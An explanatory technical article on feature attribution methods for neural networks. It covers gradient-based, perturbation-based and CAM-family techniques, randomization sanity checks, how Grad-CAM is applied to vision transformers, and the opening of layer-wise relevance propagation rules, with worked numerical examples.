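# How feature attribution methods depend on network architecture, task and type of data

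## What does a feature attribution method compute, and how is it tested?

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a machine learning model by giving each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to that output. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels; for a language model, they are words or pieces of words; for a recording, they may be short stretches of sound. People often draw the scores over the input as a heatmap, with red for parts that raised the output and blue for parts that lowered it. Engineers use the scores to find faults in a model, and a doctor might use them to see which region of a scan led to a diagnosis.

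Researchers developed many of the best-known methods in the 2010s for networks that classify photographs. Some use only the network's inputs and outputs. Others depend on details of its architecture, so a change of network, task or data can alter what the scores mean or stop a method from running.

The input is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), and f(x) is one number that the model computes from it. A classifier has one output for each class, so the user must first choose which one to explain. The attribution is a list of d scores, one for each input feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods for computing these scores and conclude that each depends on some assumption, for instance about what it means for a feature to be absent.

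### Convolutional networks, transformers and state space models

A convolutional neural network slides small filters across its input, so each filter detects the same pattern, such as an edge, at every position. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that keeps the layout of the image. Later layers combine these maps to detect larger patterns, and the end of the network turns the last maps into class scores. Many of these networks apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU) between layers. This function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

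A transformer cuts its input into tokens, such as image patches, word pieces or short stretches of signal, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Its central operation, attention, computes a weight for each pair of tokens in every layer and updates each token with a weighted mixture of the others. Any token can therefore affect any other within one layer, however far apart they are, and the weights change with the input.

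State space models, such as Mamba, process a sequence in order using a hidden state of fixed size. At each step, the model computes a new state from the previous state and the current token, then computes an output from the new state. An early token can affect a late output only through the states in between.

### The basic formulas

The simplest attribution is the plain gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes slightly. Some implementations keep only its absolute value, which doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

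Gradient times input multiplies this slope by the feature's own value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments whose total value after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar returns far more in the second investment. If an investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first. Both results are correct, but a reader who mistook the gradients for contributions would wrongly conclude that most of the money came from the second investment.

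Gradients have a further weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although x is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input. The baseline is a reference input, such as a black image, that stands for the absence of the features. The formula is

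IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example the slope is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the other half. Its average is ½, and 2 × ½ gives the full score of 1. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line.

Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and measures how much the model's output drops, f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ), without using gradients. On images, users commonly cover a whole patch with grey. The results depend heavily on the size of the patch. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the main subject of the picture stood out only with the larger patches.

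LIME and SHAP also work by removing parts of the input. LIME makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Starting from the baseline, it adds the features one at a time, measures how much each addition changes the output, and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so practical versions use a sample. Both methods treat the output as a sum of separate contributions, though a network may not combine features that way.

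### A worked example

A model that multiplies two numbers, f = x₁·x₂, outputs 6 at the input (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 6 |

For the product x₁x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, so gradient times input gives x₁ an attribution of 2 × 3 = 6. Integrated gradients averages that slope along a path on which x₂ rises from 0 to 3. The average is 1.5, so x₁ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. Occlusion sets x₁ to zero, which lowers the product from 6 to 0, so x₁ gets 6, and so does x₂ when it is set to zero instead. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. The first input added contributes 0 and the second contributes 6,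 so each gets 3.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are *complete* here, meaning their scores sum to the change in output between baseline and input. For integrated gradients this always holds if the function is smooth enough, because the scores together add up the function's slope along the whole path from baseline to input, which gives the total change in output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A score of 3 then stands for three units of output. Scores of 6 and 6 can't be read this way when the output changes by only 6, because they sum to 12.

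Removing x₁ alone does lower the output by 6, and so does removing x₂ alone, but removing both also lowers it by 6. No pair of scores can match all three facts, because scores of 6 and 6 sum to 12. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that none of the methods they compare, which include gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, can predict the effect of removing every possible subset of features unless the model behaves linearly. One number per feature cannot also represent how the features interact.

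Two methods can also satisfy completeness and still divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients attributes the entire output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature ½. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and they concede that preferring one method is somewhat subjective.

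The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of method. In the product example, integrated gradients with a baseline of (2, 0) gives scores of 0 and 6, because the baseline and the input differ only in x₂. A baseline of (1, 1) gives 2 and 3, which sum to 5, the difference between the output at the input (6) and at the baseline (1). On images, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network depends on that pixel being dark. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested the black image as a natural choice for object recognition, but Sarpong and Commey now advise a blurred or average image.

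In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) examined these effects in a small network trained on 2,000 simulated cases. One variable had an average of 2 and a coefficient of 1 in the true formula. Its score was about 1 in every case with the plain gradient, averaged about 2 with gradient times input, and was spread around zero with integrated gradients, using the average case as baseline. They argue that much of the disagreement among methods comes from such differences in what each one measures, and less from differences in quality. The disagreement is large. In a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

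### What each method needs from the network

Attribution methods require four levels of access:

- **Inputs and outputs only.** Occlusion, LIME and the general form of SHAP run on any model that a user can query. They are slow, and Ancona and colleagues mention perturbation methods that take hours for a single image.
- **Gradients.** The plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients need a model with slopes almost everywhere, which standard software can compute for nearly any neural network. The inputs must also be continuous. Words are not, so for text the user takes gradients with respect to the list of numbers that represents each word.
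- **A particular internal layer.** Class activation mapping and its descendants, such as Grad-CAM, normally use the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps still have the layout of the image.
- **A rule for every layer.** Relevance propagation (LRP) and a related method, DeepLIFT, pass the output score backward through the network and share it out at each layer. A new type of layer needs a new rule. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT in its standard form loses completeness in recurrent networks whose gates multiply two signals together.

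Methods that use layer rules, such as LRP and DeepLIFT, can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function with different internal wiring. Their scores can therefore reflect the architecture as well as the function. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that the attributions should be identical in such cases, a property called *implementation invariance*. Gradients have this property because they depend only on the function. Lacking it is a serious fault if the aim is to explain the function, but a milder one if the aim is to trace how a particular network arrived at its answer.

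### How researchers test attributions

Nobody has a list of correct scores for a real network on real data. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and these measure different things.

**Deletion tests** measure faithfulness, which is how well an attribution matches what the model relies on. The tester removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and records how quickly the model's output falls. An insertion test starts with an empty input and adds features in the same order, recording how quickly the output rises. The main objection is that an image with features removed is unlike the training data, so the output may fall only because the input is unfamiliar. One response is to retrain the network on the altered images, but this takes a lot of computation, and the retrained network is not the one the attributions were meant to explain.

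Deletion results also depend on how much the tester removes. On a digit classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that removing the first pixels chosen by occlusion had a larger effect than removing those chosen by integrated gradients, but after about 20 pixels integrated gradients had the larger effect. Two methods can also get similar results while highlighting different features. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies three methods to neural networks that plan vehicle routes. Disturbing the stop with the highest gradient score changed the network's decision in about half of all steps. Switching to integrated gradients or DeepLIFT changed that share by no more than two percentage points on average, although the methods highlighted different kinds of feature.

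**The pointing game** measures localization. A person draws a box around the object, and the method scores a hit if the highest point of its heatmap falls inside. A related measure is the overlap between the heatmap's highest-scoring area and the area the person marked. Under both measures, a heatmap scores better when it matches human expectations. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a butterfly on a leaf, where integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. If the network did use the leaf, a heatmap confined to the butterfly would score a hit but misrepresent what the network used.

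**Agreement across training runs** is a test of reliability. The tester trains the same architecture several times from different random starting weights, computes attribution scores for the same inputs on each trained copy, and compares the scores, for instance by rank correlation or by the overlap among the top tenth of features. Low agreement may mean that the method is unstable or that the copies learned to use different evidence. High agreement does not prove that the method is faithful, because a method that ignored the network and traced the outlines of the image would produce the same scores for every copy.

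**Planted ground truth** comes closest to providing a known correct answer. The tester builds data in which the useful evidence is known, for example by adding a particular word to every text of one class, and then checks whether the method gives that word a high score. The tester must first confirm that the trained model uses the planted word, because otherwise a low score might be accurate. Simulated data like Koenen and Wright's serve the same purpose for tables of numbers. Because the data are artificial, a method that finds a planted word may still miss subtler evidence.

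**The randomization test** checks whether attributions depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two versions. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downward, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them, then compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the heatmaps hardly change, the method cannot be explaining what the network learned.

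The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the weight randomization test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its heatmaps stayed nearly the same when the weights were random. They also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's shape stays visible whatever the network computes.

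Later work has made these results less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the weight test on images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passes this version because its heatmaps pick out the relevant object for the trained network but not for the random one. The result of the test depends on the task as well as the method. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a further problem reported by Binder and colleagues (2023), which is that heatmaps can stay deceptively similar because some structure from the input survives when the upper layers are randomized.

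The choice of similarity measure can even reverse the result of a randomization test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests a new form of relevance propagation by randomizing the last three layers of VGG16, an older convolutional network. The rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps was about 1.00, which suggests they were completely insensitive to the change, but a measure of structural similarity fell to around 0.5. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) studies a vision transformer with a built-in attribution map. The maps before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means the same pattern, but their top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

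Comparing a trained network with a copy that has random weights can also show how much of an attribution comes from the architecture. In the routing study, disturbing the top-scored stop changed the trained attention network's decisions about 1.7 times as often as it changed those of an untrained copy. For the graph networks, the ratio was about 3.5 or higher. Part of what the scores picked out in the attention network was therefore present before training.

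## Which methods were built for convolutional networks?

Class activation mapping (CAM), DeconvNet and guided backpropagation came out of work on convolutional image classifiers between 2013 and 2015. Each relies on a part that those networks usually had: a last layer of feature maps, pooling layers that keep the largest value in each small region, or ReLU units. Grad-CAM, introduced in 2016, needs only feature maps and gradients, so it runs on many more networks. Researchers also use it on vision transformers, which have no feature maps in the original sense.

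### Class activation mapping

Older convolutional networks passed their last feature maps through fully connected layers, where every output depends on every position, so the layout of the image was lost. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) replaced these layers with global average pooling and a single linear layer. The pooling reduces each feature map to its mean, and the linear layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of these means.

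Let Aₖ(i, j) be the activation of feature map k at row i and column j, Z the number of positions in the map, and wₖ the weight that connects map k to the chosen class. The class score is

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

This is a sum of sums, so swapping their order leaves the result unchanged:

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

The grid M is the class activation map. Its average equals the class score, so each cell's value, divided by Z, is exactly what that position contributed. (The linear layer may also add a constant, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero.)

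In a small example, two feature maps have 2×2 cells each. The first has a 4 at top left, the second has a 4 at bottom right, and all other cells are 0. The weights are 1 and −0.5. Each map has an average of 1, so the class score is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The class activation map has 1 × 4 = 4 at top left, where the first map's pattern counts for the class, and −0.5 × 4 = −2 at bottom right, where the second map's pattern counts against it. The average of the class activation map is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5, the same as the score.

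These values are exact for the cells of the last layer, but not for pixels. Zhou and colleagues draw the heatmap by enlarging the small grid to the size of the image, so that each cell covers a patch of pixels. A unit in a deep layer responds to a larger area than the patch its cell covers, so the heatmap shows only roughly where the evidence was.

The derivation also fails if anything other than averaging and one linear layer stands between the feature maps and the score. Zhou and colleagues therefore had to rebuild and retrain the networks they wanted to explain, removing the fully connected layers and, to get a finer grid, some convolutional layers. The share of images whose correct class was not among the network's top five guesses rose from 11.4% to 12.2% for VGGnet and from 11.3% to 13.2% for GoogLeNet. For AlexNet it rose from 19.5% to 26.3%, and adding two convolutional layers brought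 it down to 20.9%. A user who only wants to explain an existing network can't make these changes, because they would produce a different network.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild the network. Instead of reading the weight of a feature map from the last layer, they compute it as the average gradient of the score over all positions in the map:

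αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The heatmap is ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ), the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero.

In a network with global average pooling followed by one linear layer, the gradient of the class score with respect to map k is wₖ/Z at every position. Grad-CAM averages these gradients, so its weight for map k is also wₖ/Z, and its heatmap before the ReLU is the class activation map M divided by the constant Z. The main text of the Grad-CAM paper gives αₖ = wₖ, but its appendix derives the extra factor of 1/Z. The factor makes no visible difference because software rescales the heatmap before drawing it.

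| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | CAM | Grad-CAM before ReLU | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the 2×2 example, the Grad-CAM weights are 1/4 and −1/8. Before the ReLU, the heatmap has 1 at top left and −0.5 at bottom right, which sum to the score of 0.5. The ReLU then sets the −0.5 to zero, leaving one bright cell. The heatmap would look the same if no cell had lowered the score.

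Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to show only what supports the class, and it also improves localization. When they drew boxes around objects from the heatmaps, the error rate was about 60% with the ReLU and 75% without it. They explain that negative values tend to fall on objects of other classes. But removing those values hides part of what the network used. They also describe a second heatmap that shows this hidden part by reversing the sign of the gradients. In the example, it shows 0.5 at bottom right and nothing elsewhere, so a user who draws both heatmaps sees the evidence for and against the class.

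Grad-CAM also works on networks with fully connected layers after the feature maps, but it is no longer exact there. Suppose such a layer multiplies the top-left activation of a 2×2 map by 1, the top-right by −1 and the other two by 0. The average slope is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the map zero weight, even if an activation of 4 at top left adds 4 to the score. If there are several layers with ReLU units between them, the slopes are also accurate only for small changes to the current input.

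Some evidence suggests that the approximation is still useful. Selvaraju and colleagues compared heatmaps with the results of occlusion on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was weak for both methods, but higher for Grad-CAM (0.254) than for guided backpropagation (0.168). The researchers also trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from a search engine in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After they added more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on test images rose from 82% to 90%. This is better evidence than a plausible heatmap alone, because changing the data confirmed what the heatmaps had suggested.

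Grad-CAM heatmaps are coarse. On VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has only 14×14 cells, and the heatmaps missed thin objects such as bicycles. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that localization got steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers, because units there respond to local patterns such as edges and textures.

Later variants try to fix some of these faults. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on CAM methods. Most of the methods use the same weighted sum of feature maps and differ in how they choose the weights, which layer they take the maps from, or which output they explain:

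- Grad-CAM++ changes how the gradients are weighted so that the heatmap covers more of the object.
- LayerCAM keeps a separate positive gradient for each position instead of averaging. This avoids the cancellation in the fully connected example and allows finer heatmaps from earlier layers.
- Score-CAM doesn't use gradients. It enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask over the image, and takes the network's score on the masked image as the weight.
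- Ablation-CAM removes each feature map and measures the effect on the score. In the 2×2 example, removing the first map lowers the score by 1 and removing the second raises it by 0.5, which matches the classifier's own weights.
- Eigen-CAM uses principal component analysis to find the strongest common pattern in the feature maps.
- Finer-CAM explains why the score of one class is higher than that of a similar class, which helps with closely related categories such as bird species.

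Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM avoid the problems of gradients, but they run the network many more times. All six still need a grid of activations whose cells correspond to places in the image.

### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used DeconvNet to show which pattern in an image had activated a particular unit. The user keeps that unit's activation, sets all others in its layer to zero, and runs the network in reverse. At each layer, DeconvNet undoes the pooling, sets negative values to zero, and then applies the layer's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

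Pooling is the difficult step to undo, because max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region, for example the 7 among 1, 7, 3 and 2, and discards its position. DeconvNet therefore records the position of each maximum during the forward pass, in what Zeiler and Fergus call *switches*. On the way back through the network, it puts each value in the position its switch recorded.

DeconvNet is very close to the plain gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) points out that both methods pass a signal backward through flipped filters and, in a max pooling layer, send it to the position of the maximum. They differ only at the ReLU units. The gradient stops at any unit whose input was negative in the forward pass. DeconvNet ignores the forward pass at this point and stops any backward signal that is negative. Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014)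 introduced, applies both rules.

| Unit's input in the forward pass | Signal coming back | Plain gradient passes on | DeconvNet passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the gradient uses information from the layers below to determine what to block, while DeconvNet uses information from the layers above.

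This difference matters in a network without max pooling, where DeconvNet has no switches and nothing in its backward pass depends on the image except the strength of the unit it starts from. For a given unit, it produces the same pattern for every image, only brighter or darker. *Striving for Simplicity* reports an experiment on a network with no pooling layers. DeconvNet showed recognizable patterns for units in the first three layers, which respond to simple patterns, but no clear structure for higher ones. Max pooling was then added to the trained network to obtain switches. DeconvNet failed completely without switches, while guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without them, because the record of which ReLU units were on ties its result to the image.

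Average pooling causes the same problem, because it has no maximum to record. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) found that DeconvNet pictures showed many of the image's edges with max pooling but no discernible structure with average pooling.

Guided backpropagation can do without pooling but needs ReLU units, because it differs from the plain gradient only in what those units pass back. Most vision transformers instead use GELU, a smooth curve that lets small negative values through, so its units are not simply on or off. For such a network, a program that alters only ReLU units would return plain gradients labelled as guided backpropagation. A user could block negative signals at the GELU units instead, but that would be a new method, and tests of the original would be little evidence of how well it works.

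### Why guided backpropagation gives such clear pictures

Guided backpropagation became popular because its pictures are sharp, while plain gradients look noisy. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that this sharpness has little to do with the network's decision. They prove that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image when applied to a small convolutional network with random weights, which has learned nothing about any class.

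About half of a large set of random filters will respond positively to a given image patch, and each of those resembles the patch slightly. Guided backpropagation adds up only those that also have a positive connection to the class score. Their random differences cancel out and the slight resemblance remains, so the sum looks like the patch. The plain gradient adds the same filters with positive and negative signs at random, so the resemblance cancels too and only noise is left.

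DeconvNet without pooling also gives noise, because it includes filters that did not respond to the patch. Max pooling mostly selects positions where a filter responded, so with pooling DeconvNet behaves much like guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues suggest that this imperfect selection may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet pictures.

The number of filters needed for a close copy of the image grows with the size of each filter. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough when each filter covers 3×3 pixels in three colours. A network whose filters covered the whole image would need far more. The pictures are therefore clear partly because convolutional networks use small filters.

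The proof covers only networks with random weights, but experiments on trained networks are consistent with it. Nie and colleagues found that on VGG-16, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet gave almost the same picture whichever class they chose to explain, while the plain gradient changed greatly. Selvaraju and colleagues showed people heatmaps for photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which one each heatmap depicted. When the heatmaps came from guided backpropagation, people chose correctly in 44% of cases, no better than guessing.

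Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested a wider group of methods that change the rules of the backward pass. For every method except DeepLIFT, the results did not depend on the weights of the network's later layers, which turn general patterns into a decision about a class. There is still no complete theory, and *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that most earlier explanations cover one behaviour at a time.

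*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that guided backpropagation did pick out the object that determined the label. This finding and the results above can both hold, though they seem to contradict each other. Training changes the early filters too, so the pictures may show which kind of object the network learned to respond to, even if they can't show which of several classes a given part supports. The plain gradient passed the same test, so the test gives no reason to prefer guided backpropagation.

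Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation picture. It raised the share of correct answers in the experiment with two objects to 61%, because Grad-CAM limits the picture to the right region. The fine detail inside that region, such as the stripes on a cat, still comes from guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Grad-CAM failed their randomization tests, while Grad-CAM alone passed. A user can reasonably treat the region, but not the detail inside it, as evidence about the network's decision.

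### Where a vision transformer could have a feature map

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so anyone who applies Grad-CAM to one must choose a substitute for them. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes six candidates in each transformer block.

A standard block takes in a list of tokens and normalizes each one. Several attention heads then compute weights between the tokens and mix their contents, and the block adds the result to the original tokens. After a second normalization, a small network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately, and the block adds that result to the tokens as well.

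| Place in the block | What it contains | What a heatmap from it describes |
|---|---|---|
| After the first normalization | The tokens before this block mixes them | How the features at each position, as earlier blocks left them, relate to the score |
| Attention weights | One number for each pair of tokens in each head | How strongly one token draws on the others, usually the class token on the patches |
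| Output of an attention head | The mixture that each token has received | Features gathered at each position, possibly from anywhere in the image |
| After the second normalization | Each token with that mixture added | A position's own features together with what it has gathered |
| Output of the MLP | The change that the MLP makes to each token | Features that this one step adds |
| Output of the block | Everything each token carries at that point | The accumulated result of all blocks so far |

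In the first block, the first place holds information about single patches only. In every later block, earlier attention has already mixed the tokens, so even at the first place a token may contain information from other parts of the image. The popular software library pytorch-grad-cam commonly uses this place.

Unlike the other five quantities, the attention weights record how tokens are connected and contain none of the visual features. An attention heatmap can show that the class token attends strongly to one patch, but not which features it receives from that patch.

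**From tokens to a grid.** The next step is to arrange the tokens as an image. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16 patches gives 14×14 = 196 patch tokens. Most vision transformers also have a class token, which collects information for the final decision and doesn't correspond to any patch. The user removes it and lays out the other 196 tokens in their original order. If each token is a list of 768 numbers, the result has the same shape as 768 feature maps of 14×14 cells, so the Grad-CAM formula runs without an error. For attention weights, the user typically takes each attention head's weights from the class token to the patches and treats them as one feature map.

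Grad-CAM weights each feature map by an average gradient. In a transformer, the user can average the gradients over the patch tokens or use only the gradient at the class token. The two choices can give very different heatmaps, especially in the last block.

In a standard vision transformer, the final classifier receives only the class token. The patch tokens cannot affect the score after the last block's attention step, so their gradients after that step are zero, and a heatmap weighted by those gradients is blank. Wall and colleagues saw nearly blank heatmaps in the last layer for this reason.

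Weighting by the class token's gradient does produce a visible heatmap after the last attention step, but it is hard to interpret. It highlights patch tokens whose features resemble those that matter in the class token. Those patch tokens can no longer affect the score, so a faithful attribution would give them zero. This problem does not arise before the last attention step, because the patches can still influence the class token.

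**Combining the attention heads.** If two heads give a patch values of 3 and −2, adding them before the ReLU gives 1, while applying the ReLU to each head first gives 3 + 0 = 3. Wall and colleagues list both procedures as valid.

A model with 12 blocks, six places in each block and two kinds of gradient weighting allows 144 heatmaps of one image for one class. Wall and colleagues drew many of these heatmaps for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some highlighted the dog, some highlighted the surroundings, and others looked almost inverted. Heatmaps from the middle layers often matched the dog better than those from the last layer.

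Models that combine images and text leave fewer options for computing a heatmap. In a cross-attention layer, the words of a text draw information from the patches of an image. The values computed after the attention weights correspond to words and have no spatial layout, so only the normalized image tokens and the attention weights can be turned into a heatmap. The attention weights give a separate heatmap for each word. The heatmap for "dog" in a caption shows which patches matter to the link between that word and the image, which is not the same as a heatmap for the class "dog" in an image classifier.

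### How papers report the method

Wall and colleagues also checked how researchers handle these choices. On 17 April 2026 they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onward that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept papers from the open archive of the main computer vision conferences, the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and the journal *IEEE Access*. They screened the remaining 550 or so by hand and read all 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a vision transformer.

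| What the paper offered in support of its method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only references to methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A justification, or a reference to a transformer version that it used | 26 | 15% |
| A reference to work on a transformer version, without saying that it used that version | 18 | 10% |
| Only a reference to the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 | 10% |
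| No reference to any work on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 described their own transformer version in enough detail to tell it apart from the others. The other 13 each reused one of those versions, and eight of them used the one from ALBEF, a model for images and text. Nine of the 13 versions weren't used again in the sample. Even among these better documented papers, several didn't specify exactly which part of the block they used or what they did with the class token.

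The 15% share may be too high, because when a paper relied on an earlier transformer version, Wall and colleagues added that earlier work to the sample, which raises the number of papers with a justification. But the audit mostly counts references and explanations, and a paper that names only the software library could still be reproducible if it also gives the layer and settings. The sample covers only three sources, so the percentages may differ elsewhere, for instance in medical journals.

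The audit shows that readers often can't tell which of the many possible heatmaps they are looking at, and that authors are free to pick the one that looks best. It doesn't show that any particular heatmap is wrong. In 135 of the papers the heatmap was only an illustration. Another 23 used it as a working part of a system, for example to produce a first outline of an object, and 17 used it for measurements. In those 40 papers an unreported choice can change the results as well as the pictures.

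The problem also affects comparisons between methods. Wall and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Chefer, Gur and Wolf compare a new transformer method with Grad-CAM. The paper's version of Grad-CAM uses the class token's part of the last attention layer, which Chefer and colleagues describe as the best way they had found to apply the method. Outperforming that version doesn't show that the new method would outperform the other versions of Grad-CAM.

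### Is a grid of tokens good enough?

Many users would say that Grad-CAM heatmaps work in practice on transformers. The order of the patches is known, so the tokens can legitimately be put back into a grid. Each block adds to a token instead of replacing it, so a token can keep much of the information from its own patch. Wall and colleagues do not claim that Grad-CAM is impossible on transformers.

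The mathematics partly supports this defence. Some vision transformers have no class token and average the patch tokens before a final linear layer, so the derivation of CAM applies to them unchanged. Suppose four patch tokens hold the pairs (4, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 4), and the final weights are again 1 and −0.5. The score is 0.5, and Grad-CAM before the ReLU again gives 1 at top left and −0.5 at bottom right. The grid is as valid as it was for the convolutional network, at least as a division of the score among token positions.

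Grad-CAM also relies on each token's position matching the part of the image its information came from. If attention swapped the contents of the top-left and bottom-right tokens, the average and the score would stay the same, but the heatmap would mark the wrong corner. Real networks are unlikely to make such a clean swap, but any mixing moves information away from its original patch, and the Grad-CAM formula can't detect this. Deep convolutional units also respond to wide areas, though their filters collect information from around a fixed point, while attention can collect it from any token. Eshghi and colleagues list the match between tokens and pixels among the remaining difficulties for CAM methods on transformers.

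With a class token the defence is weaker, because Grad-CAM at the output of the last block assigns the score to patch tokens that no longer affect it. A user has to apply Grad-CAM at an earlier point, and the formula does not determine which one. The terrier heatmaps suggest that middle layers can work well, but they come from one photograph, and Wall and colleagues judged them by eye. A heatmap that matches the dog is a sign of good localization, but not of faithfulness. To check faithfulness, a user would have to choose the layer, place and weighting before running a deletion test.

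## How is relevance traced through attention and other newer layers?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a network's output score backward through its layers. Each type of layer needs a rule for dividing the score it receives, called relevance, among its inputs. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP for image classifiers in 2015. One rule covers most of a simple convolutional network, but attention, normalization and the recurrent state of a state space model need their own rules, and researchers disagree about what those should be.

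### The rule for a linear layer

A neuron j in a linear layer adds up contributions aᵢwᵢⱼ, where aᵢ is the activation of input i and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to the neuron. If the neuron has relevance Rⱼ, each input gets a share in proportion to its contribution:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The fractions for each neuron sum to 1, so its inputs receive all of its relevance and the total stays the same. A ReLU unit has one input and one output, so the relevance passes through unchanged, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the identity rule. Repeating these steps down to the input produces scores that sum to the output, a property called conservation. It is the same as completeness with a baseline whose output is zero.

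In practice, a little relevance is lost. If a layer adds a constant (a bias), the share of relevance assigned to that constant doesn't reach any input. Some is also lost because software adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

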